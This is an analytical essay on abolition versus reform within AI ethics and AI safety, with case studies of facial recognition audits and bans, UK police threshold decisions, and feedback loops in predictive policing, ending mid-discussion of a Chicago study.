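# Abolition and reform within AI ethics and AI safety, and the alliances between the two camps

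## The two camps, and what abolition and reform mean in each

Two groups of researchers and advocates try to limit the harms of artificial intelligence, and they often distrust each other. The ethics camp works mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the loss of rights. The safety camp works mainly on catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Some in the ethics camp want governments to ban technologies such as facial recognition, while others want to test and correct them. Some in the safety camp want to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), while others would let it continue under conditions. A campaigner who wants a technology stopped may therefore have opponents in her own camp and allies in the other.

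### Where the camps come from

The ethics camp grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and the academic study of how technologies and societies shape each other. It became prominent in the second half of the 2010s, after a run of scandals that the data scientist Ben Green reviews in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). In 2016, for instance, the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. New York University opened the AI Now Institute in 2017, and the field's main conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, first met in February 2018. Meanwhile, many companies published ethical principles. Green and other critics called much of this "ethics-washing", meaning that firms adopted the language of ethics to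 fend off regulation. Almost from the camp's start, people in it have suspected that reforms may mainly serve the institutions they are meant to correct.

The safety camp has different origins. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace it to problems in control theory that scientists stated in the mid-twentieth century. Its present members come largely from a community that wants to reduce existential risk, above all the risk of human extinction. Many of them draw on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, the view that people should give heavy weight to the interests of future generations. Their central technical worry is the alignment problem, which is that nobody knows how to specify human aims completely enough for a very powerful system pursuing them to do what people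 actually want.

The camps disagree partly because they judge the risk of uncontrollable AI differently. Most of the safety camp expects that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Most of the ethics camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is close to zero. They also have different values. Safety researchers tend to consider the interests of the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, whereas ethics researchers give priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens today.

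Bristow and colleagues present much of this portrait as a stereotype they want to challenge, and they also object to the camps' names. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police tool is not a safety matter for the person it harms. The name "ethics" doesn't separate the camps either, since longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. The division was also less sharp in 2021 than it later became. That year, Green listed OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman had founded in 2015 to counter an "existential threat" from AI, among the technology industry's coalitions for safe and ethical AI.

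### The dispute of March 2023

The quarrel reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The letter's signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories' gravest concerns were about the future, above all that machine minds might one day outnumber and replace people. But they also mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs, and they asked governments for watermarks on synthetic media,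 a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

The works they cited included a 2021 critique of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four replied through DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had made these proposals themselves two years earlier. But they rejected the framing, because they considered talk of "powerful digital minds" to be fearmongering and hype, and they blamed longtermism for it. They named three harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build their products, synthetic media spread and reproduce oppression, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands.

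They called for regulation that would require companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model architectures, and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted the people most affected by these systems, such as gig workers, migrants and artists, to have a say. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell added that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

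The reply overstated its case when it said that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter's watermarking proposal, which the reply had just praised, bears directly on synthetic media, the second harm on the reply's list.

The reply rests on the distraction argument, the more general claim that attention to speculative risk displaces attention to present harm. Regulators, funders and journalists have limited time and money. If they spend a large share of both on stories about extinction, less remains for people whom an algorithm has already wronged. Critics in the ethics camp add that the safety camp is better organised, recruits students more effectively and has placed sympathetic people in influential posts. Some people in the safety camp deny that they have the larger share of resources, and the two sides also dispute how far one camp's gain is the other's loss. A blunter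 answer is that if uncontrollable AI is a real prospect, working only on bias does nothing to prevent a much larger disaster.

The displacement claim could be tested by measuring whether concern about present harms falls when extinction enters the news, but DAIR asserted it without offering such a measurement. DAIR also argued that describing software as a mind with purposes of its own shifts responsibility from the companies that build it to the software itself. This could happen even while press coverage of bias was growing, so the second charge could hold even if the first were false. Neither charge settles how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard almost any attention to it as wasted, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten will not, however attention is divided.

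### Abolition and reform before AI

The vocabulary of abolition in AI comes from movements against prisons and policing. An abolitionist thinks a technology or practice should end because no correction would make it acceptable, while a reformist would let it continue under tests, corrections and rules. Prison abolitionists want a society without prisons, and many also want one without police. Akbar's *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform* opens with a 2014 speech in which Rachel Herzing, a co-founder of the American abolitionist organisation Critical Resistance, described how people come to this view. She and others had once thought that better policing would free them from police violence, but they no longer did.

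The dispute between abolition and reform is much older than these movements. The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg argued that people who choose legislative reform in place of revolution are pursuing a different goal, not the same goal more slowly. Abolitionists who accept her argument must still decide which partial changes to support, because they can do very little if they refuse them all but may strengthen what they want to end if they accept them all.

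In the 1960s the philosopher André Gorz, writing about workers under capitalism, distinguished two kinds of reform. A reformist reform, he wrote, "subordinates its objectives to the criteria of rationality and practicability of a given system". A non-reformist reform is based on what people need and what should become possible. Its supporters choose this partial change because it weakens the system it alters and makes larger change possible. Akbar, a law professor, stresses in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* (2023) that Gorz also required such a reform to shift power, with the people who demand the change carrying it out or controlling it. The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore later applied the idea to prison abolition, looking for changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control".

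The standard examples come from policing. Critical Resistance (2022) publishes a chart that assesses proposed changes by whether they reduce funding to police, challenge the notion that police increase safety, reduce the tools and tactics police have, and reduce the scale of policing. In its assessment, body cameras fail all four tests. They cost money, they suggest that policing is safe when officers do it properly, and they give police another means of surveillance, which officers can switch off. Supporters see cameras as a way to hold officers to account, but Critical Resistance classes them as a reformist reform. Its example of a step towards abolition is cutting the number of officers. Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022) propose a fuller test with five criteria. A radical reform shrinks the harmful system, relies on forms of organisation that contradict the prevailing ones, shifts power to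 the people directly affected, acknowledges and repairs past harm, and improves those people's material conditions or at least does not worsen them.

The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act of 2020 illustrates a drawback of such tests. The bill would have banned chokeholds and no-knock warrants and narrowed officers' legal immunity, but it would also have committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the police and promoted body cameras. Akbar treats it as reformism, an effort to protect the legitimacy of the police while protesters were demanding that cities defund them. Yet several leading civil rights organisations endorsed the bill and police unions opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it mainly served the police. It passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. People who share a cause can disagree strongly on this point. When the campaign 8 Can't Wait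 promoted a short list of police reforms, the abolitionists of 8 to Abolition called it "dangerous and irresponsible".

An observer cannot always tell the two kinds of reform apart from the demand alone. In *A Horizon Beyond Legalism*, Akbar imagines a coalition that wants to cut a police budget by five per cent. One member group sees the cut as a step towards abolishing the police, while another hopes it will restore the police to a proper, somewhat smaller role. For Akbar, the cut is non-reformist only as part of a longer struggle to build popular power. Two people may likewise sign the same call for an AI moratorium with different aims.

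Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, applied Gorz's distinction to algorithms. His main example is pretrial detention in the United States, where courts often hold defendants who cannot pay bail. Many reformers, including some data scientists, proposed replacing bail with risk assessment, in which a statistical tool estimates how likely each defendant is to miss trial or be arrested again, and the court uses that estimate to decide whether to detain them. Reformers can then try to make the tool more accurate and fairer between racial groups. Green argues that even a perfectly fair tool would leave pretrial detention in place and lend it new legitimacy. The alternative is to end cash bail and pretrial detention. He compares reformism to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best immediate step and so can miss a much better solution that is further away. The comparison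 shows that small improvements can mislead, but not that a better solution exists or is achievable.

Some advocates came to share his conclusion. In July 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups signed a statement published by the Leadership Conference Education Fund. It called on jurisdictions to end secured money bail and release most accused people before trial without using risk assessment tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted the tools, stopped supporting them in February 2020.

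### Four positions

Both camps include abolitionist and reformist demands, which gives four positions. In the ethics camp, the 2018 statement is abolitionist and the call for disclosure rules is reformist. In the safety camp, the Future of Life Institute has made both kinds of demand. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2023 it had joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter on AI licensing that proposed three American policies against both current and future harms. Responsible scaling policies, in which developers commit in writing to add safeguards or stop when their models reach stated capabilities, are also reformist.

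| | Stop it | Let it continue under rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethics camp** | Leadership Conference Education Fund and more than 100 groups: release most accused people before trial, without risk assessment tools | DAIR: require companies to disclose training data and model architectures |
| **Safety camp** | Future of Life Institute: prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support | Future of Life Institute with Encode Justice: license AI in the United States |

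The word "abolitionist" applies to the lower left cell only by an analogy that still has to be tested, and people in the safety camp rarely use it for themselves. The 2025 prohibition comes with conditions for lifting it, so its supporters allow that superintelligence might one day be acceptable. The signatories of the 2023 letter went further, saying that they did not want a pause on AI development in general and that they looked forward to a flourishing future with the technology. Both positions differ from prison abolition, whose supporters do not look forward to a safer prison.

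Many people also fit more than one cell. The 2023 letter combined a demand to stop with a long list of rules for what would follow. Its critics at DAIR made the reformist demand for disclosure, but also denied that society must accept ever larger models and choose only the pace. Bristow and colleagues argue that there are more than two camps, and that people whose views cut across the usual divisions are useful because they help the groups understand each other.

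With these cautions, one can ask whether people cooperate more readily with those who share their demand or with those who share their camp. An ethics researcher who wants facial recognition banned might work with a colleague who audits the same systems for bias, or with a safety campaigner who wants superintelligence prohibited. She should be readier to sign letters, lobby and campaign with the campaigner if the demand matters more, and with the auditor if the camp does. Counting joint projects or co-authored papers would not settle the question, because people in one camp attend the same conferences and would often work together even if they cared only about demands.

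The exchange of March 2023 suggests that camp affects alliances more than shared demands do. Both sides wanted watermarks and legal responsibility for developers, and both objected to leaving the decisions to unelected technology leaders, yet they quarrelled in public. This is weak evidence, though, because their main demands differed: the letter called for a halt to training, while the reply called for transparency. A fairer test needs cases in which people from both camps had the same main demand.

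## Facial recognition: auditing it or banning it

Facial recognition divides the ethics camp sharply, even though both sides rely on evidence from the same few researchers. The software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers from other photographs. When someone unlocks a phone, it compares their face with the owner's stored face, which engineers call verification. Police usually want identification, in which the software compares one face with thousands or millions of others. They can do this after a crime, with a still from a security camera, or live, by scanning everyone who walks past. Reformists want to find out how often the software fails, and for whom, so that someone can correct it. Abolitionists think police shouldn't have this power, however well the software works.

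### How an audit works

Reformists audit facial recognition in cycles. An auditor builds a test set in which each group is well represented, measures the errors for each group separately, and publishes the results, naming the vendors. The vendors correct their products, and the auditor tests them again.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) set the pattern for such audits. It examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. About 80 per cent of the people in one existing test set and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin, so these sets could hide failures on darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament and very different typical skin tones. A dermatologist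 settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru then split the scale into a lighter and a darker half.

Overall, the three products made errors on 6 to 12 per cent of the faces. For darker-skinned women the error rate ranged from 20.8 per cent (Microsoft) to 34.7 per cent (IBM), while for lighter-skinned men it never exceeded 0.8 per cent. To check whether poor photographs from some countries explained the difference, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces, and found the same pattern.

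They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them the following February, naming the companies. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
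|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and their overall error rates fell too, so they did not have to trade accuracy for fairness. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public naming helped, but nobody had measured those two in 2017, and they may have been improving as well. Vendors can also make a measured bias much smaller by choosing which answers to count. When IBM repeated the test itself, it reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent, because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

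Guessing a person's gender is also a different task from recognising the person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on verification and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Correcting these errors can also harm the people it is meant to help. IBM gathered photographs from Flickr to make its data more diverse, but the people who had posted them had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

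### What recent tests show

Whether the racial gap has closed since then depends on the system and the settings its users choose. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persist in NIST's latest verification results. In February, researchers writing in The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* had argued that the systems in use in the UK, the US and some other countries no longer have this problem. They cited NIST's 16 leading algorithms, which all fail to recognise the right person less than 1 per cent of the time with a false match rate of 0.3 per cent. But those are overall rates, and *Gender Shades* had already shown that overall rates can hide large differences between groups.

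British police data support the same point. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search their national database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. When the right person is in the database, the software finds them more than 99 per cent of the time. The bias appears when the right person is not in the database and the software returns somebody else. At one of the lower settings, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9 per cent.

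Police could already reduce this bias by raising the software's threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be to count as a possible match. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and raised the threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in late 2025, and its deputy commissioner called the silence disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec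 software* notes that police were still using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times. The audit had identified the bias and corrections were available, but police preferred the setting that gave them more leads. Public naming puts much less pressure on a police force looking for suspects than on a vendor that wants to sell to everyone.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports settings at which the laboratory found no significant variation between demographic groups. It also leaves the police free to consider changing the settings later as "a matter of operational policy". The police lowered the threshold in 2024 in the same way.

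Tests of live facial recognition have had mixed results. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the laboratory's test of a Corsight product found no statistically significant demographic differences at thresholds of 55 and 63. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, the software found 89 per cent of those it should have found. When Cambridge researchers tested Corsight's technology in the field with Essex Police, it identified only 50.7 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It also recognised Black participants more reliably than others, at a rate 14.2 percentage points higher than for white participants. ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단* reported that four of the six false identifications were of Black people, who made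 up about 24 per cent of observations. Six errors are too few to prove much, but Essex Police suspended its deployments while it worked with the vendor on improvements.

The Home Office's main defence is that trained officers check every match, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Inspectors who reviewed searches of recorded images in 2026 found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a Home Office survey of people who use the police database, roughly a third either wrongly believed that a match counts as legal evidence of identification or were unsure.

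### Why accuracy may not be enough

Abolitionists could accept all these measurements and still object to the purpose of auditing. The programmer Nabil Hassein raised this kind of objection in "Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition" (2017), before *Gender Shades* appeared. He argued that the people who control this technology on any large scale will mostly be those who already oppress Black people, such as the police, so Black people have no reason to help it recognise them. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin similarly argues that inclusion in a technology isn't always a benefit, because greater visibility can expose people to institutions that already watch them too closely. A phone should be able to recognise its owner's face, for example, but she may be better off if a police camera can't.

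In the Essex trial, the software was most accurate for Black participants by the usual measure, since it found them most often. On a real street, a Black person on a watchlist would therefore be more likely to be stopped than a white person on the same list. People who trust the watchlist will want the software to catch more of the white people on it, while people who think that police put the wrong people on watchlists will see each gain in accuracy as more harm, and testing the software cannot show which view is right.

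Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, made a broader case for a ban in "Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression" (2018). People cannot easily hide or change their faces, governments already hold large collections of named photographs, and the cameras are already in place. Following someone through a city once took a team of officers, which protected nearly everybody from being followed. Facial recognition removes that protection even if it never makes a mistake. Hartzog and Selinger doubted that ordinary regulation could hold once people had grown used to the technology. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of computing, compared facial recognition to plutonium in a 2019 article. He argued that it is so hazardous, and has so few legitimate uses, that governments should forbid nearly all uses of it. He also thought that sorting faces by numerical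 features lends itself to racial classification, and that a more balanced dataset would not change this.

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that in a recent trial on London's railways, police spent £320,000 on live facial recognition and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The technology produced one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests. An auditor who counted only mistakes would rate the trial as excellent, but abolitionists consider the scanning itself harmful, and an error rate doesn't measure that harm.

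This argument supports a ban only if no law could confine an accurate system to acceptable uses. Otherwise, it supports strict limits. The reversal of the British threshold is some evidence that no law could, since police dropped a safeguard within weeks when it became inconvenient. But they were free to drop it, so the episode does not show what they would have done under a binding rule with an outside enforcer.

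### Moratorium or permanent ban in San Francisco

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. VentureBeat interviewed people on several sides of the debate and identified the central question as whether to stop the technology permanently or only until good rules existed.

Aaron Peskin, a supervisor, supported the ban and said that even a system that treated races equally would be "uniquely dangerous and oppressive". Brian Hofer, a lawyer who helped write the ban, expected the software to improve, which worried him most because it would lead to "perfect surveillance". He admitted that police might use the software to catch kidnappers and murderers, but he thought its use would then spread to everything else. He also feared that lawsuits over facial recognition could bankrupt Oakland, where he chaired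 the city's privacy commission and the police were in their sixteenth year of federal monitoring for racial profiling.

Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, wanted a national moratorium on police use of facial recognition. In 2016 she and her colleagues had concluded that the technology could benefit people if it was regulated, but governments did not regulate it and police kept using it. New York's police told the researchers that they had no records, then handed over 3,700 pages after two years in court. Garvie's conditions for lifting a moratorium were compulsory tests for bias and accuracy, minimum standards for photographs, close supervision by courts and public reports. She also wanted an outright ban on live scanning and searches of driving licence databases, so her position was abolitionist for some uses and reformist for others.

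Mutale Nkonde, a policy analyst who had helped to draft a federal bill on algorithmic accountability, saw a moratorium as a route to a ban, because it would give researchers time for more audits, which would give lawyers firmer grounds. This resembles Gorz's non-reformist reform. But a moratorium can also lead away from a ban. Massachusetts and Washington were considering moratoriums that would last until the systems could recognise all Americans. These would end once vendors fixed the bias, which is when Hofer's fear of perfect surveillance becomes most serious. A ban won by citing error rates may likewise be open to repeal once the errors are fixed.

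Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed both a ban and a moratorium. He thought a ban would leave the police with old tools, and he preferred accuracy audits and minimum standards. Chad Steelberg, who ran Veritone, a company that sold facial recognition to police, called a ban foolish, but he agreed with Hofer and Garvie that police should not use live recognition to monitor people who have committed no crime.

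### Auditors who want a halt

Supporters of San Francisco's ban cited audits of Amazon's and Microsoft's software. This gives reformists one of their better replies to the abolitionists, because without the audits the campaign would have had far less to show legislators. Eight days after the vote, in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a House committee, the auditor Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress to halt police adoption "unless and until appropriate regulatory mechanisms are put in place". She later signed a coalition letter that asked President Biden for a federal moratorium, according to Ruane, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and Buolamwini also concluded from their re-audit that threats to privacy and civil liberties remain even as gaps in accuracy shrink. That is the abolitionists' main premise, although it is not a demand for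 a ban.

People harmed by facial recognition errors may want police to stop using the technology rather than improve it. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition wrongly identified him as a shoplifter. At a congressional hearing in 2021, he urged Congress to stop police from using the technology and endorsed a moratorium bill, Common Dreams (2021) reported. During the hearing, the campaigner Evan Greer complained that the talk of "oversight" came directly from industry lobbyists who opposed a moratorium.

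Companies sometimes pulled back from facial recognition before legislators required it. In June 2020, amid protests against police killings, IBM announced it would leave the business, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell the technology to police departments until there was federal regulation. In *Defund Facial Recognition*, a Black activist linked these announcements to the older demand to defund the police. The audits had weakened the companies' case, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered at least as much.

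### Licensing each use

The reformists' most practical objection to bans is that they have gaps. San Francisco's ban covered city departments but not shops, landlords or federal agencies. In *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), including Buolamwini, argued that American laws dealt with a patchwork of uses, places and periods, and that only a new federal office could cover them all. Their model for the office was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States.

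Under their plan, a manufacturer would state the intended use of each application, including the conditions in which it works. The office would then place it in a risk class, much as the FDA puts tongue depressors in a low class and pacemakers in a high one, and riskier uses would face more controls. For high-risk uses, someone would have to approve each deployment in a new setting as well as the product itself, just as a doctor prescribes an approved drug to a particular patient. Manufacturers and users of medium- and high-risk systems would have to keep statistics on false matches, missed matches and reported harms, and a persistent pattern of errors could lead to a recall. The proposal left room to ban whole categories of use.

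Such an office might have prevented what happened in Britain if its approval had covered the match threshold and police had needed permission to change it. But the analogy with medicine is weak in one respect, because doctors prescribe drugs to help patients, who can usually refuse them, while police scan people to help an investigation, often without their knowledge. An office comparing risks with benefits would therefore have to weigh one person's privacy against a benefit to someone else, and technical expertise in facial recognition can't settle that.

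The benefits are also less certain than supporters suggest. The Home Office says that searching recorded images helps police find suspects faster and identify missing or dead people. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has credited facial recognition with 1,700 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police. But that figure does not show how many of those people the police would have found anyway, and the 2026 inspection found that forces could not clearly show that searching recorded images had improved their performance. Many forces kept poor records, so the technology may still be useful, but nobody can yet weigh a measured benefit against the harms.

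Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to search for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law that allows such uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours. The Act does not ban searches of recorded footage but regulates them as a high-risk use, so a British-style search of custody photographs would remain lawful in principle. How much the ban on live use restricts police would depend on how strictly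 judges read the exceptions.

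## Predictive policing: correcting it or ending it

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police can decide where to patrol and whom to watch. The ethics camp is as divided over it as over facial recognition. A program that directs patrols can become more biased the longer police use it, whereas a biased face-matching program keeps making the same errors until someone changes it. Researchers understand how the bias grows, and some have worked out a correction, but abolitionists doubt that it addresses what is wrong with predictive policing.

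### How the feedback loop works

The best-known product, PredPol, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. It starts with a constant background rate of crime for each small area of a city. Every recorded crime then temporarily raises the forecast for that area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and police patrol the areas with the highest totals. The comparison is flawed because police find many crimes only where they go, while scientists detect tremors wherever they happen. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a remark that with earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere". If police patrol one district more than another, they record more crime there, and the software sends them back to it.

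In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simple model to prove how far this feedback can go. Each day, one officer visits either district A or district B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

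Let *p* be the share of red balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes to A. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that a visit to A or to B turns up a crime. On any day, the chance of adding a red ball is *pa* and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − *p*)*b*. A new red ball raises A's share in proportion to 1 − *p*, and a new black ball lowers it in proportion to *p*. The expected change in A's share is therefore proportional to

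*p*(1 − *p*)*a* − *p*(1 − *p*)*b* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

This is positive whenever *a* is larger than *b*, so A's share keeps drifting upwards until the officer goes only there. Even if a visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, all patrols end up in the second. If the rates are equal, there is no drift, but patrols are not necessarily split evenly. The final split depends on chance and on the records the police started with.

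The correction changes only which crimes go into the urn. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball differs in colour from the first. The chance of adding a red ball is now *pa*(1 − *p*), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − *p*)*bp*. Both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels, so new records come from A and B in the ratio *a* to *b*. A's share settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*).

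Suppose that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, and that police already make 80 per cent of their visits to A. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 visits.

| | District A | District B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Crimes found | 480 | 100 | 82.8% |
| Records kept under the correction | 96 | 80 | 54.5% |

Without the correction, district A receives 80 per cent of the visits but supplies 82.8 per cent of the new records, so its share rises. With the correction, police keep a fifth of the new records from A and four-fifths of those from B. A's share of the kept records is then 54.5 per cent (0.6/1.1), and it would be the same for any starting split in which both districts get some visits.

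Ensign and colleagues also simulated the problem with data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier test of PredPol. The district with the most recorded drug crime had 609 incidents, and another, picked at random, had 7. Yet public health data suggested that drug use was only about 1.6 times as common in the first district. If patrols were proportional to drug use, 61 per cent would go to the first district. The uncorrected urn sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near 61 per cent. Filtering the data that went into PredPol also worked, although its forecasts remained noisy. In the model, crime reports from residents' calls weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it.

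The loop doesn't depend on sophisticated software, so a city that cancels its predictive software and goes back to maps of past crime may still have the problem. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method in which police use simple statistics to find areas with a lot of past crime. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore and found a loop in both. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some runs the bias led to over-policing in white neighbourhoods, which earlier studies had not found.

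### What the correction leaves out

The correction is an example of debiasing, which means changing data, a model or a decision rule to reduce differences in error or treatment between groups. It works only if the rates at which police find crime and residents report it match the true crime rates, and they may well not. Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but officers in A stop and search people twice as readily, so a visit has a 0.6 chance of turning up a crime in A and a 0.3 chance in B. The corrected share for A is then two-thirds instead of one-half, because the correction stops the software from exaggerating the recorded difference between the districts but doesn't remove the part caused by the extra searches in A.

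Relying on residents' reports does not solve this either. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated crime in Bogotá using the rates at which victims in each district report it. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, regardless of how much crime there was. People who distrust the police may call them less often, and a system that relies on calls would then overlook crimes against them. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if reports are skewed.

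In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) writes about the scores that courts use before trial. He argues that researchers treat arrest records as facts about individuals, when the records describe how police deal with different groups. Adjusting predictions to meet a mathematical definition of fairness can leave this mistake in place.

Even with perfect data, someone has to decide what patrols are for. The urn model assumes that a district with 60 per cent of the crime should get 60 per cent of the police. That makes sense if patrols protect people, but less sense if residents experience them as a threat. In the worked example, police find 480 crimes in district A, and the correction discards 384 of the records to keep them out of the next forecast. This does nothing for anyone the police stopped, searched or arrested. A corrected system could send patrols where its designers intended and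 still do most of the harm that abolitionists object to.

Supporters of the software can cite a field trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues also discuss. On some days analysts chose where to patrol, and on others an algorithm did. The researchers found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. This is useful evidence against the claim that the algorithm immediately made policing more biased than it was under the analysts. But the trial did not track where patrols went after long use, when the feedback loop would have had time to develop. It also compared the algorithm only with ordinary policing, which abolitionists reject too.

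### The same evidence in Chicago

In 2012 Chicago's police department began using a "heat list" of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to commit or suffer violence. The department dropped the list in 2019, after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. In 2022 Rotaru and co-authors at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that forecasts where violent and property crime will occur. They presented it partly as a way to audit the police. By modelling arrests separately from crimes, they found that when crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose with it, whereas in poorer areas arrests fell without a corresponding fall in crime. They concluded that police with limited resources were prioritising wealthier neighbourhoods, and suggested allocating patrols by need.

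Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, approached 62 people in and around the city and interviewed 18 about this bias. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers, including one of the algorithm's developers, and five worked in or with the public sector, including two police officers. No police department had deployed the algorithm, and several interviewees had not heard of it before. Ziosi and Pruss sorted the answers into six uses of the evidence, which they call reform, reaffirm, reject, reveal, reframe and repair.

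Reformists took the finding as a reason to distribute patrols better. A senior researcher said that the worst-affected neighbourhoods were both over-policed and under-policed, and that residents facing violent crime ask for more police. Others blamed prejudice in individual officers and proposed training. But not all reformists wanted the software. The developer did not want police to use it directly to allocate patrols, and one officer feared that such systems would keep his colleagues at their desks when they should be out among residents.

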